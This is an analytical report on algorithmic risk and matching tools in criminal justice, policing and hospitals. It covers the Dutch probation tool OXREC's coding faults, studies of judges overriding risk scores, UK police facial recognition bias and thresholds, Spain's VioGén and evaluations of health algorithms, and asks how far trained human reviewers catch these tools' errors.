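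It is also unclear whether the tool was more often too lenient or too harsh. In the simulation, 75% of the scores for general reoffending were too low, so many people concluded that the tool had been too lenient. But the swap lowered scores only for people with six months or more in detention, and the 75% may just reflect how many of the imaginary people were in that group. Officers also use OXREC for suspects and for people who received no prison sentence. If most of the people they assessed had never been in prison, the swap would have made the tool too harsh more often than too lenient.

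The comparison also assumes the original model was correct, including its use of migration background. Part of the 21% therefore comes from omitting a characteristic that the services had good reason to omit. In his letter, Rutte attributed the whole figure to software faults, which overstates what a programmer could have prevented. Because the inspectors compared one formula with another, and not with what people went on to do, the simulation can't show how many predictions were wrong.

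If the services kept the answers that officers entered, they could resolve all these questions by rerunning those answers and comparing both versions of the score with later convictions.

### What officers did with the score

In 2023 and 2024, officers' final judgments matched OXREC's result in 78% of cases. On its own, this figure is weak evidence of automation bias, because officers might have reached the same judgment without the tool. However, the software showed officers the score immediately before they gave their own conclusion, and the inspectors thought this order encouraged them to reach a similar one.

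Researchers at VU University Amsterdam found in 2021 that the OXREC score and criminal history were the two strongest influences on officers' final judgments, and that the score was the strongest when officers judged the risk of violence. The researchers did not consider it decisive for general reoffending. The inspectors interviewed five officers. Some said that OXREC counted as much as their own assessment, that it meant they had to think and justify less, or that it sometimes decided doubtful cases. Others insisted that they still had to give full reasons and could depart from the score. Five officers are too few to represent a national service, but their accounts are consistent with the VU analysis.

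The training gave officers mixed instructions. *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* records that the material described the tool as an aid that did not replace their judgment. But in a podcast, the services' own training academy told officers that their judgment without the tool was as reliable as tossing a coin. It also suggested that when OXREC gave a low risk and the officer thought the risk was medium, the officer should check whether the percentage was a point or two from the boundary and adjust the professional judgment accordingly. Errors in the simulation averaged about five points, so a distance of one or two points meant very little.

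Officers did not learn for whom the tool was less reliable. They also could not see the weights, so they couldn't tell which answers had produced a high score. Yet the services already had material for a useful list of failure cases. The Dutch version was known to omit severe mental illness, and the effect of this omission was predictable. An officer who knew this could have raised the estimate for a person with psychosis, although deciding by how much would still have been difficult.

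No such list could have included the swapped formulas, because nobody knew about them. Experienced officers may have felt that prisoners' scores looked low, but their training discouraged them from trusting that feeling. Their disagreements with the tool might still have helped reveal the error. Officers' judgments differed from OXREC's in 22% of cases, or about 9,600 a year. If officers had regularly judged prisoners to be riskier than the tool did, and people outside prison to be less risky, an analyst who sorted the disagreements by detention history would have had a reason to look at the code.

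The same organisations trained staff far more thoroughly for three other tools, which score men suspected or convicted of sexual offences. That course lasts about six months, the manuals run to more than 560 pages, and officers can see how many points each answer adds. The inspectors found no coding faults in these tools. Officers' judgments matched the tools' results in 82.1% of cases, slightly more often than with OXREC. So more training does not necessarily lead officers to override a tool more often, and it shouldn't if the tool is good. Nobody knows whether these tools are good enough, because the services have never tested any of them on their own clients, and two have had no Dutch test at all.

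### Why publication did not expose the faults

OXREC's formula and weights have been in an open-access journal since 2019, but they describe the model that the services meant to use. The faults were in separate software that only the services ran.

A defence lawyer could in principle have discovered the swap. According to the Algorithm Register, the Dutch government's public list of its algorithms, the officer's report goes to the client, the prosecutor and the judge. The report includes OXREC's percentage, so a lawyer who also had the 13 answers could have recalculated the score. But this takes some statistical skill, and lawyers had little reason to suspect a simple arithmetic error in a tool with Oxford's name on it. The inspectors found references to OXREC in 97 published court rulings, so people who could have questioned the scores did see them.

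Publication helped one critic find a problem in the design. In 2020 the law professor Gijs van Dijck pointed out that a neighbourhood score can stand in for ethnicity, because people with a migration background are concentrated in certain areas. The probation services replied that the questionnaire did not ask about ethnicity, and the minister that the score measured socio-economic status. Neither explained why the score could not also stand in for ethnicity. Over the next five years, the services took no steps to measure or prevent discrimination.

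The services defended the neighbourhood score by saying that it changed the predicted probability by only 0 to 2 percentage points on average. That limits the possible harm, but it also makes the score hard to justify, since the tool would predict almost as well without it. The inspectors concluded that both the neighbourhood score and income probably act as substitutes for race or nationality, and that the services had not met the strict conditions for using them. The inspectors did not measure whether the tool treated any group worse.

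The published formula allowed an outsider to criticise the model's design, but the coding faults stayed hidden until someone with the power to demand the code compared it with the formula. The services could have done this themselves in an afternoon. They had too few software tests to catch the errors, and nobody was clearly responsible for the algorithms. Publishing the details and correct scores of a dozen imaginary people would have made the check easy for staff and outsiders, provided that somebody ran those cases through the live software.

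### The pause

The inspectors told the probation services' directors about their first findings in July 2025. The services fixed the swap that autumn but kept using the tool. On 15 December, the Algorithm Register's *OxRec (Oxford Risk of Recidivism Tool)* still listed it as in use, and its impact assessment field was empty. The services suspended the tool on 12 February 2026, the day the inspectorate's findings became public. At the earlier rate, officers would have used it about 25,000 times between the warning and the suspension.

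Members of parliament asked why this had taken so long. State secretary Van Bruggen, who had succeeded Rutte, replied in the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Struijs (50PLUS)* (2026) that a pause would affect many officers' daily work and that the services needed time to agree on new procedures. This reply has some merit, because people also make errors when they judge risk without an algorithm. But the services could have warned officers and judges about the swap in July without changing any procedure.

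During the pause, officers complete the rest of their structured assessment and a colleague may review it. The Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's *Beslisnota beleidsreactie rapport Risicovol algoritmegebruik* (2026), an internal briefing, states that the aim is to bring OXREC back once all the improvements are in place, because it makes advice more efficient and consistent. The services promised to verify the software fully before any restart and to investigate the neighbourhood and income questions. The ministry expected to update parliament in autumn 2026. It is unclear whether the tool had returned by early December.

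It is also unclear whether anyone received the wrong sentence because of a score. The inspectors did not study how the scores affected officers' advice or judges' decisions. In the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Coenradie (JA21)* (2026), Van Bruggen said there were no known cases of people who had demonstrably received unjustly heavier punishments because of a score, but this is not very reassuring because nobody had looked. Both state secretaries maintained that a later investigation could not establish the effect because nobody can reconstruct an officer's judgment afterward.

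They are probably right about individual cases, but researchers may still be able to estimate the overall effect. People with scores of 49% and 51% are very similar, yet OXREC labelled a score of 49% medium risk and a score of 51% high risk. If officers' advice became noticeably harsher at 50%, the label was probably the cause. Researchers could also compare advice from before and after the suspension. Economists in the United States have used similar comparisons to find out how judges use risk scores.

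### The COMPAS dispute

American research on these scores grew partly out of an argument about COMPAS, the tool at issue in *Loomis*. For *Machine Bias* (2016), the news organisation ProPublica obtained the COMPAS scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and checked who faced new charges within two years. Among people who did not reoffend, the tool had rated 45% of Black defendants as medium or high risk, compared with 23% of white defendants. Northpointe, the vendor, replied that a given rating indicated much the same likelihood of reoffending for both groups. Of the people rated medium or high risk, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants reoffended.

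Both sets of figures were correct. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed in 2017 how they fit together:

false positive rate = [*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)] × [(1 − PPV) ÷ PPV] × *s*

Here *p* is the share of the group that reoffends, PPV is the positive predictive value, and *s* is the share of reoffenders whom the tool flags. Suppose that PPV and *s* are both 60% in two groups. The false positive rate is then 40% in a group where half reoffend and about 17% in a group where 30% reoffend. An imperfect tool cannot equalise PPV, *s* and the false positive rate when the groups reoffend at different rates, so someone has to choose which matters most. In such data, "reoffending" means a new arrest or charge, which depends partly on whom the police watch.

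ProPublica measured these error rates without seeing Northpointe's formula, whereas the Dutch inspectors found the swap in OXREC without any outcome data.

### What judges do with scores

*Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2024), by Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac, examined Virginia's introduction of risk scores in sentencing in the early 2000s. One aim was to keep low-risk people convicted of nonviolent offences out of prison. Judges received the score and could ignore it. Judges, unlike probation officers, have to weigh aims besides preventing crime, and the study found that this complicates any attempt to count their overrides as mistakes.

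Risk scores influenced judges, who gave longer sentences than before to people with high scores and shorter sentences to people with low scores. But Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, and judges seemed to rely on the scores less over time.

Age is part of the explanation. Young people reoffend more often, so the tool gave them higher scores, but judges regularly treated them leniently anyway. Courts have long regarded youth as a reason for a lighter sentence, because a 19-year-old may be less to blame than a 40-year-old who commits the same crime. A judge who is lenient for this reason may know that the risk is high.

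Training Virginia's judges to predict better would not have changed those decisions. Training could, however, have explained how much of a score came from age, so that judges knew when they were accepting a higher risk by giving a lighter sentence. Legislators and appeal courts should decide whether judges ought to do this, and trainers shouldn't settle the question by treating every departure from the scores as an error. Judges also used the scores less over time, which suggests that a single training session at the launch would not have been enough.

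Bail decisions are a cleaner test because the judge has a narrower task, which is mainly to predict whether a defendant will miss court or commit a crime before trial. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), by Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang, examines these decisions. Nobody knows what a detained defendant would have done if released. But cases reached the judges more or less at random, so each judge saw a similar mix of people, and the more lenient judges released some whom others would have detained. The researchers used those releases to estimate how defendants would have behaved if stricter judges had not overridden the algorithm to detain them.

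Researchers found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of their overrides were no better than random. Random overrides raise the error rate of any tool that is right more than half the time, according to the earlier override formula. The other 10% of judges beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. These judges were more likely to use relevant information the algorithm lacked and less likely to overreact to dramatic events.

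This is a strong argument against simply encouraging judges to override more. A court could instead show judges how their own past overrides turned out, and teach them what the successful 10% do. The study doesn't establish that the other 90% could learn to do the same, since the successful judges may have had better judgment to begin with. If the others can't improve, a court might do better to require a second opinion before an override.

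Judges can also override defaults unequally. A 2011 Kentucky law made release without cash bail the default for defendants with low or moderate risk scores. Alex Albright found in *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019) that judges overrode this default more often for Black defendants with moderate scores than for similar white defendants. A court would have to compile override rates by race and risk score before a trainer could discuss them with judges.

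Kosuke Imai and colleagues ran a randomized trial of a risk score in Dane County, Wisconsin, for *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2023). None of the studies above randomly chose which judges or cases had a score. The trial tested the Public Safety Assessment, which uses nine facts about a defendant's age, current charge and record to estimate the risks that the defendant will miss court or commit a new crime. Staff calculated it for about 1,900 cases but gave it to the judge in only half of them, chosen at random. Any systematic difference between the halves must therefore come from the judge seeing the assessment.

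The assessment made little difference to the judge's decisions or to what defendants did afterwards. There were some signs that it led to milder decisions for women and stricter ones for men whom it rated as risky, but these results were preliminary. In a later analysis of the trial, *Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?* (2025), Eli Ben-Michael, Imai and colleagues found that the recommendations did not make decisions about cash bail more accurate. Following the recommendations automatically would generally have been worse than letting the judge decide, with or without the assessment.

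Dane County's result does not necessarily contradict the finding that most judges should not have overridden the algorithm, because the studies covered different tools, judges and places, and measured different things. Angelova and colleagues assessed the quality of overrides, while Ben-Michael and colleagues assessed all decisions together. Training judges to defer to the tool would probably have made decisions worse in Dane County, but it might have helped most of the judges in Angelova's study. Courts need to measure how their own judges and their own tool perform before they decide whether to train judges to defer to it.

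## Can trained officers make up for a face-matching system that has not been openly tested?

When critics ask whether face matching is biased, police forces tend to answer that an officer checks every match before anyone acts on it. In *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020), the Court of Appeal had to decide whether that check was enough to satisfy equality law.

### The failsafe in South Wales

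Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner in Cardiff, challenged South Wales Police's use of live facial recognition. The force had set up cameras on about 50 occasions between May 2017 and April 2019, and may have scanned 500,000 faces. Its software, NEC's NeoFace Watch, compared each face with those of 400 to 800 people on a watchlist and alerted an officer when two faces were similar enough. The officer then looked at both pictures, and if they seemed to show the same person, nearby colleagues could stop the passer-by.

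The public sector equality duty requires public bodies to consider how a policy might affect people of different races and sexes, among other groups. A lower court had ruled that the force met this duty, partly because the officer's check served as a "human failsafe".

The Court of Appeal disagreed, reasoning that the duty concerns how a public body reaches its decisions, so checking individual matches does not fulfil it. People also make mistakes, especially when identifying someone they have never seen before, which is why English judges warn juries about eyewitnesses. In any case, Bridges's complaint was that the force had not found out whether its software might be biased, and it could not find that out by checking matches one at a time.

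The judgment also gives an example of the failsafe in practice. On 21 December 2017 the software produced ten possible matches in a Cardiff shopping street, two of them wrong. Officers did not intervene in one of those two cases, which implies that they approached the wrong person in the other. Two cases are far too few to measure how well officers caught the software's mistakes.

### Why an officer's tally could not show bias

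The lower court had also relied on evidence from a police constable, Dominic Edgell, who reviewed the 290 alerts from about a year of deployments.

| | Alerts | Correct | Wrong | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 188 | 64 | 124 | 34% |
| Women | 102 | 18 | 84 | 18% |

Edgell concluded that the software showed no bias by gender or ethnicity. Many of the wrong alerts for women involved two people on the watchlist with unusually generic facial features, which may explain some of the gap in the last column.

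That column shows the positive predictive value, but the bias Bridges feared would appear in the false positive rate. To calculate that rate, Edgell would have needed to know how many men and women walked past the cameras. If 100,000 people did and half were women, the software wrongly flagged 0.17% of the women and 0.25% of the men. If only a quarter were women, it wrongly flagged 0.34% of the women and 0.17% of the men. The same 290 alerts could therefore mean that the false positive rate was higher for men, or that it was twice as high for women.

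Nobody could recover the missing numbers because the system deleted the data of people who did not trigger an alert. This protected their privacy, but it also kept even well-trained officers from detecting bias through experience with the system.

### The vendor's training data

Anil Jain, a computer scientist at Michigan State University, gave evidence that the force could not rule out bias without at least knowing how many men, women and people of different races were in the software's training images. Paul Roberts, who worked for the vendor's group, replied that the details were commercially sensitive, but said the images contained roughly equal numbers of male and female faces and a wide range of ethnicities.

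The Court of Appeal did not choose between the two experts. It said the vendor's secrecy might be understandable but did not enable the police to fulfil their "non-delegable" duty. The force had never tried to satisfy itself, directly or through independent verification, that the software was free of unacceptable bias.

The vendor's secrecy about its training images mattered less than the dispute over it suggests, because the balance of those images does not establish whether error rates are equal across demographic groups. The force could have learned more from a black-box test on volunteers, which would not have required the vendor to disclose anything.

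The court accepted that there was no evidence that the software was biased, but said that relying on this "put the cart before the horse", because the force had a duty to check for it. Bridges also won on privacy and data-protection grounds. The only remedy was a declaration that the force had acted unlawfully, which both sides agreed was enough. The court did not order the force to stop using the cameras.

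The National Physical Laboratory, Britain's national measurement institute, later tested NeoFace. According to Computer Weekly, the laboratory found that at one setting the software would falsely match one person in 6,000 against a watchlist of 10,000 faces. At lower settings it produced more false matches, and significantly more for Black people than for Asian or white people, so its fairness can depend on the setting. The government has since told a parliamentary committee that independent testing means forces now satisfy the equality duty, Computer Weekly reports.

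### What the threshold does

Face-matching software gives each pair of faces a similarity score, and the *threshold* setting is the lowest score that counts as a possible match. Raising it removes innocent lookalikes from the results, but also some of the people the police are looking for.

The clearest figures on this trade-off come from a test of a different tool, the face search in the Police National Database. Police use it after a crime to compare a picture, such as one from a doorbell camera, with about 19 million photographs taken of people in custody. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), which the Home Office published that December, reports how the search performed on 401 volunteers, most of them from agencies for actors and extras and the rest police cadets. The testers built a database of about 180,000 custody photographs, split equally between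 men and women and between Asian, Black and white people.

They ran 3,513 searches for volunteers whose photograph was in the database and 3,914 for volunteers whose photograph was not. The table's second column gives the share of the first set that found the right person. The other columns give the false positive rate, which here means the share of the second set that returned somebody.

| Threshold | Right person found | False positives: white | Asian | Black | Black women only |
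|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

At 0.80, the figure for Black people combines very different rates for women (9.9%) and men (0.4%). The rate was also much higher for people in their twenties (5.2%) than for those over 41 (0.1%).

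A high threshold creates a different inequality. At 0.90 the search returned no false positives, but it found only 87% of the Black volunteers who were in the database, compared with 91% of the white and 98% of the Asian volunteers. No threshold eliminates both false positives and missed matches, so whoever sets it is deciding which errors to accept.

A false positive may make a suspect of someone with an old custody photograph who happens to look like the person in the doorbell picture. The two usually belong to the same demographic group, so many of the false candidates come from the groups whose pictures police search most often. The National Physical Laboratory calculated that this could affect the balance between groups more than the algorithm's own bias does.

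The rates in live use could be higher than in the test. The volunteers' photographs were mostly clear, and the real database is about 100 times larger, so it is more likely to contain a stranger who resembles the person in the picture. In the laboratory's NeoFace test, a watchlist ten times as long produced ten times as many false matches. The exact rates for small groups are also uncertain. Only 60 of the volunteers were Black women, and their rate of 9.9% has a standard error of 2.6 percentage points. Even so, the gap between Black women and Black men is much too large to be due to chance.

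### What the officers' check can correct

The Home Office describes several human safeguards. Everyone who uses the database is trained by the College of Policing, the professional body for police in England and Wales. The operator and then the investigating officer compare the faces. Officers must treat the result as intelligence, not evidence, and look for other evidence before acting on it. After the test, the police reissued their training and guidance to remind operators of these safeguards.

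The National Physical Laboratory tested only the algorithm, not the operators' checks, so how well the safeguards work is unknown. They seem likely to catch many errors, because an operator can notice a scar or a difference in age, and an investigator may learn that the candidate was in prison on the day of the crime.

But comparing faces is hardest in these cases, because the software has searched a huge database for the closest resemblance, and a false candidate will often look very much like the person in the picture. Later checks can fail too. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests tied to face recognition errors in the United States by March 2026. Police held one of those arrested, Porcha Woodruff, for 11 hours over a carjacking when she was eight months pregnant,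 although surveillance footage showed that the suspect was not pregnant.

Operator checks also leave the inequality in place unless operators are better at rejecting false candidates from some groups than from others. Suppose police run 10,000 searches for white people and 10,000 for Black people, none of whom is in the database. At a threshold of 0.80 and the test's error rates, operators would see false candidates in 4 searches for white people and 550 for Black people. If they wrongly accept a tenth of these, they will pass on 0.4 false matches for white people and 55 for Black people. A second, equally careful check would reduce these numbers to 0.04 and 5.5, but a false match would still be about 137 times as likely in a search for a Black person as in one for a white person. The second check may also catch fewer errors than this, because an investigator who knows that a trained operator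 has confirmed the match may examine it less critically.

Operators could do better if they knew where the errors were concentrated. Suppose, in another invented example, that one in ten of the people police search for is in the database. At a match threshold of 0.80, the right person would appear in only about 53% of the searches for Black women that returned a candidate, compared with more than 99% of those for white people. An operator who trusted both results equally would be making a mistake, which they could avoid by demanding stronger corroboration when the search is for a Black woman.

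Training officers on a known failure case would be impossible without the laboratory's figures. In its account of the reissued training, the Home Office mentions only long-standing safeguards, which is closer to a general warning to be careful.

### Knowing about a fault without fixing it

Police chiefs knew that the face-matching search was biased more than a year before the public did. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that the chiefs learned in September 2024 that it was more likely to suggest wrong matches for women, Black people and people aged 40 or under. Home Office tests in 2022 had already found more false positives among women and differences between racial groups.

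The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the UK's forces, responded by ordering a higher threshold. According to its documents, this significantly reduced the bias, but the share of searches producing a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the council reversed the decision the following month.

The complaint deserves to be taken seriously because, at the current rate of about 25,000 searches a month, the higher threshold would cut the number of searches with a possible match from 14,000 to 3,500. The change would have left serious crimes unsolved if many of the 10,500 lost results contained the right person, but if most contained only lookalikes, forces would have lost little and saved investigators' time.

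The laboratory's test cannot settle this. Raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 lost only about 7% of the correct matches, but a dark or blurred picture of the right person could easily score below 0.90. The council could have taken a few hundred searches that returned a candidate at 0.80 but not at 0.90 and counted how many led to a confirmed identification. Wilding and Boffey report complaints from forces but no such count.

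The Home Office and the council refused to tell Wilding and Boffey what threshold police now use. However, the Home Office stated that, when a person is in the database, the search finds them more than 99% of the time at the operational setting. In the laboratory's results, this happens only at thresholds of about 0.80 or below, so police are probably using a setting at which the differences between groups are large.

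The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection, was also unaware of the bias. In its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), dated 5 December, deputy commissioner Emily Keaney said the office had learned of it only the week before. She called this disappointing, given the office's regular contact with the Home Office and the police. The post of biometrics commissioner, another possible check, stood empty for just under a year until November 2025, according to Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan*.

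The laboratory had done an auditor's job by finding a fault that operators could not have measured. But it worked for the Home Office and had no power to raise the threshold or suspend the search. The police chiefs did raise the threshold, but they answered to forces that wanted more leads. Outsiders who might have objected had not seen the results. An audit of this kind protects people only if the auditor can publish the findings or someone independent of the users can act on them.

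### The Home Office's reply

A Home Office spokesperson told Wilding and Boffey that the department took the findings seriously and that trained officers carefully review every result. By November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches. This is somewhat reassuring, but nobody knows how many people police have questioned because of a false match, and a force might not realise that an arrest was wrongful. The Home Office also asked the police inspectorate to examine the matter and expected the inspection to begin by the end of March 2026.

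The department's main remedy is a replacement algorithm, which it says testers found to have no statistically significant bias. It expected the replacement to be in use in 2026, but now says forces can start rolling it out in 2027. If forces keep using the old algorithm until then, a year's delay means about 300,000 more searches with it. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* points out that Cognitec released the tested version of the old algorithm in 2020 and has updated it several times since. Installing one of those updates might have reduced the bias sooner, but the update would also have needed testing.

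A finding of "no statistically significant bias" is also a weaker assurance than it sounds. The National Physical Laboratory judged the differences between groups at a threshold of 0.85 too small to assess as significant in a test of that size, but the false positive rate was 1.2% for Black women and zero for white people. Across thousands of searches a month, that difference would affect many people.

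The new algorithm will also have a threshold. The Home Office says that it "can be used at settings with no significant demographic variation", but this does not guarantee that police forces will use those settings. In 2024, forces successfully lobbied against a fairer setting that was available to them.

### How often officers depart from the tool

Relying on officers makes sense only if they are willing to disagree with the software. Spain has one of the few published figures on how often police do so. Its interior ministry launched VioGén in 2007 to assess the danger to women who report violence by a partner or former partner. An officer fills in a form with 35 risk indicators, and the software adds up the weighted answers and assigns one of five risk levels, from "unappreciated" to "extreme". The level determines how much protection the police provide, and officers can raise the level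 but not lower it.

Eticas' *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022) reports that in 95% of cases officers keep the level the system assigns. Eticas, an organisation that audits algorithms, took this figure from a 2014 study and concluded that officers were handing the decision over to the system.

Officers may have been deferring to the score, but as with OXREC, frequent agreement does not prove it. If officers could not lower a risk level in 2014 either, the 95% also includes cases in which they thought the risk was overstated but could not change it. Eticas also cites research suggesting that officers relied on the score more when the pandemic increased their workload. This is better evidence of automation bias, because a heavier workload gives officers no more reason to think the score is right.

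Officers may also wrongly trust the levels as a measure of danger alone. According to Eticas, the designers of an earlier version set the cut-offs partly to match the number of women in each level to the resources available for protecting them. In 2021 about 87% of active cases were in the lowest two levels, and fewer than 1% were rated high or extreme. A woman's "low" rating may therefore reflect police budgets as well as the danger she faces. An officer who knew this would have more reason to raise a borderline score.

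Only outcome data could show whether officers were right to leave so many scores unchanged, and Eticas had none from the ministry. Eticas first contacted the ministry in 2018 and later offered a free, confidential audit, which the ministry never accepted. The official in charge of VioGén also declined to disclose the exact formula, according to AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence*.

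Eticas therefore audited VioGén from outside, with a foundation for survivors of abuse. It analysed public records of women killed by partners or former partners, and interviewed women who had been through the system and their lawyers. Its report, *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, found that 80% of the women interviewed described problems with VioGén and only 35% knew their own risk score. Women in contact with such a foundation may not be typical, so these percentages are a poor guide to all users. But they reveal a weakness that inspecting the code would not, because a woman who does not know her score can hardly tell the officer that it is too low.

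Dutch motorway police have much more freedom with iTrechter, the number-plate tool, because they choose which hits to follow up. The Algemene Rekenkamer notes that a hit alone does not entitle them to use their powers, and that they must also observe other suspicious behaviour. This requirement is a stronger safeguard than a second look at the same data, because the officer has to find new evidence.

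No one knows whether it works, because the motorway team does not record what its hits lead to. The auditors found that this omission was not general practice with iTrechter, so keeping such records seems feasible. The police do try to tighten a profile when they notice it picking out innocent members of a particular group. But this depends on officers spotting a pattern in the cars they happen to stop, and Edgell's tally shows how unreliable that can be.

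### The law planned in November 2026

The UK government proposes an independent watchdog to advise on standards and scrutinise police use of facial recognition, according to the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), published on 4 November. In extreme cases, if a force breaks the rules, the watchdog could seek a court injunction to stop it using the technology. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026) adds that the watchdog will take over and expand the work of existing oversight bodies. Five bodies currently share oversight of police facial recognition.

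Police technologies will also have to be independently tested for bias by age, gender and race. The Home Office already required this for algorithms it funded, according to techUK's *Home Office launches consultation on legal framework for police use*. The new rule should therefore mainly affect tools that forces buy with their own money.

The announcement sets no standard for officer training. It quotes a former head of counter-terrorism policing who welcomes officers making the final decision, but it does not say what those officers should know about the software's errors. It also does not say who will choose the threshold or whether forces must send test results to the watchdog.

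Those details would have mattered in 2024. The face search had been independently tested, so a rule that required only testing would have changed nothing. A watchdog with the power to seek an injunction could have acted, but only if someone had told it about the results. A stricter rule would require forces to publish each test and use only the settings that passed. Forces could still argue for a lower threshold, but they would have to give the watchdog evidence of how many correct matches they were losing.

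In the *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), William Webster, the current Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed the plans, particularly the promise of compliance powers. He had asked for a body that could audit and inspect as well. But the statement says the proposals lack detail on how meaningful oversight will work in practice, how national standards will emerge and whether the watchdog will have enough money and expertise. Webster had also seen police forces use live facial recognition in different ways, which a single test of the software would not reveal.

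Some critics, including the civil liberties group Statewatch, want more control than the government has offered. In its *Submission to Home Office consultation on a new legal framework*, Statewatch called for broad bans on live facial recognition. If police were allowed to use it in exceptional cases, Statewatch wanted an independent body to approve or refuse each request. Prior approval would prevent some misuse rather than respond to it afterwards, but it could be slow in an emergency. It would not cover the 25,000 database searches a month unless Parliament extended it to them.

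The government intends to put its plans into a Police Reform Bill, which it had not yet laid before Parliament when Webster commented on 17 November. In the meantime, the existing regulators remain responsible. In August 2026, the ICO called on police forces that use facial recognition to follow its recommendations on handling data (Muncaster, 2026, *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Roll*).

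## What have outside checks and clinical staff each caught in hospital algorithms?

Hospitals are better placed than police forces to check their algorithms, because medical records usually show what later happened to each patient. Outside researchers have used these records to find serious faults in two widely sold tools.

### Cost in place of illness

Care-management programmes give extra support to patients with complex illnesses. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, examined a commercial algorithm that helps choose these patients. The hospital they studied automatically put forward patients whose scores were in the top 3% and prompted doctors to consider those in the top 45%.

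The researchers had the scores, the insurance data the algorithm used as inputs, and health records for about 6,000 Black and 43,500 white patients. They also knew the developer had designed the algorithm to predict each patient's medical costs over the next year.

Black and white patients with the same score went on to cost about the same, so the algorithm passed when judged on costs. The researchers then compared the scores with signs of illness, such as high blood pressure and poorly controlled diabetes, and found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. At the cut-off for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients.

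The fault lay in the *target variable*, the quantity that developers train a model to predict, which in this case was cost. Cost is a convenient stand-in for need because insurers already record it, but it understates the needs of people who have trouble getting care. Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than equally ill white patients.

Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of patients selected for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. That figure describes an ideal selection, which no real model achieved. In the models they trained themselves, the Black share of the highest-risk group was 14.1% when the model predicted costs and 26.7% when it predicted chronic conditions.

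The developer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found the same bias. The developer and the researchers tried a score that combined predicted illness with predicted cost, which reduced the gap in chronic conditions by 84%. The study describes an experiment, so it doesn't show how many hospitals later received a corrected product.

Doctors influenced who joined the programme, so the study could also measure how much of the algorithm's bias they corrected. They corrected a small part, far less than changing the algorithm's target variable would have.

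### Eight patients for each case of sepsis

Andrew Wong, who led the 2026 study of Epic's updated sepsis model, had tested the original in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021). The University of Michigan was already an Epic customer, so Wong's team could compare the model's scores with patients' records without the formula. They studied 38,455 hospital stays, 2,552 of which involved sepsis.

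Epic had reported that its sepsis model gave a patient with sepsis a higher score than one without it 76% to 83% of the time, but at Michigan it did so 63% of the time. At an alert threshold within Epic's recommended range, the model flagged 6,971 stays, of which 843 involved sepsis, a positive predictive value of 12%. Staff would have had to assess about 8.3 flagged patients for each one with sepsis. The model's *sensitivity*, the share of sepsis cases it caught, was 33%.

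If staff had reassessed a patient every time the score passed the threshold, looking for sepsis within the next four hours, they would have made 109 assessments for each case. Many of the true alerts were also redundant, and only 183 of the flagged patients had sepsis and had not received timely antibiotics. The hospital would therefore have had to assess 38 flagged patients for each one whose treatment the alert might have sped up.

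The model also performed poorly in some places outside Michigan. Tuttle and colleagues note that in outside tests, its first version scored from 47%, slightly worse than a coin toss, to 83% on the same ranking measure.

### What the update changed

The original version of Epic's sepsis model used antibiotics as an input, so it could warn of sepsis after a doctor had already begun treating it. Wong and colleagues report that the 2022 version addressed earlier criticisms of the method. Epic may have planned some of the changes before the outside criticism.

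The table compares the 2021 results with those for the new version. For the new version, the researchers set each health system's threshold to catch 60% of cases.

| Version and health system | Sepsis cases caught | Positive predictive value | Flagged patients per true case | Alerts per case within four hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, Michigan | 33% | 12% | About 8 | 109 |
| Updated, Michigan | 60% | 13% | About 8 | 69 |
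| Updated, Oregon | 60% | 26% | About 4 | 60 |
| Updated, Emory | 60% | 25% | About 4 | 24 |
| Updated, MetroHealth | 60% | 20% | About 5 | 43 |

The figures in the top row are not strictly comparable because the two studies defined sepsis differently, but Wong and colleagues ran both versions on the same patients. When each was set to catch 60% of cases, the original flagged roughly 7 to 14 patients for each true case, and the update flagged 4 to 8. The update's true alerts also tended to come before doctors had ordered tests or antibiotics, by a median of 1.4 to 7.1 hours depending on the health system.

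The 60% figure excludes patients who met the criteria for sepsis in the first hour without a blood count. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan, so the update caught about 42% of all cases there. Some of the excluded patients may have been so obviously ill on arrival that nobody needed an alert.

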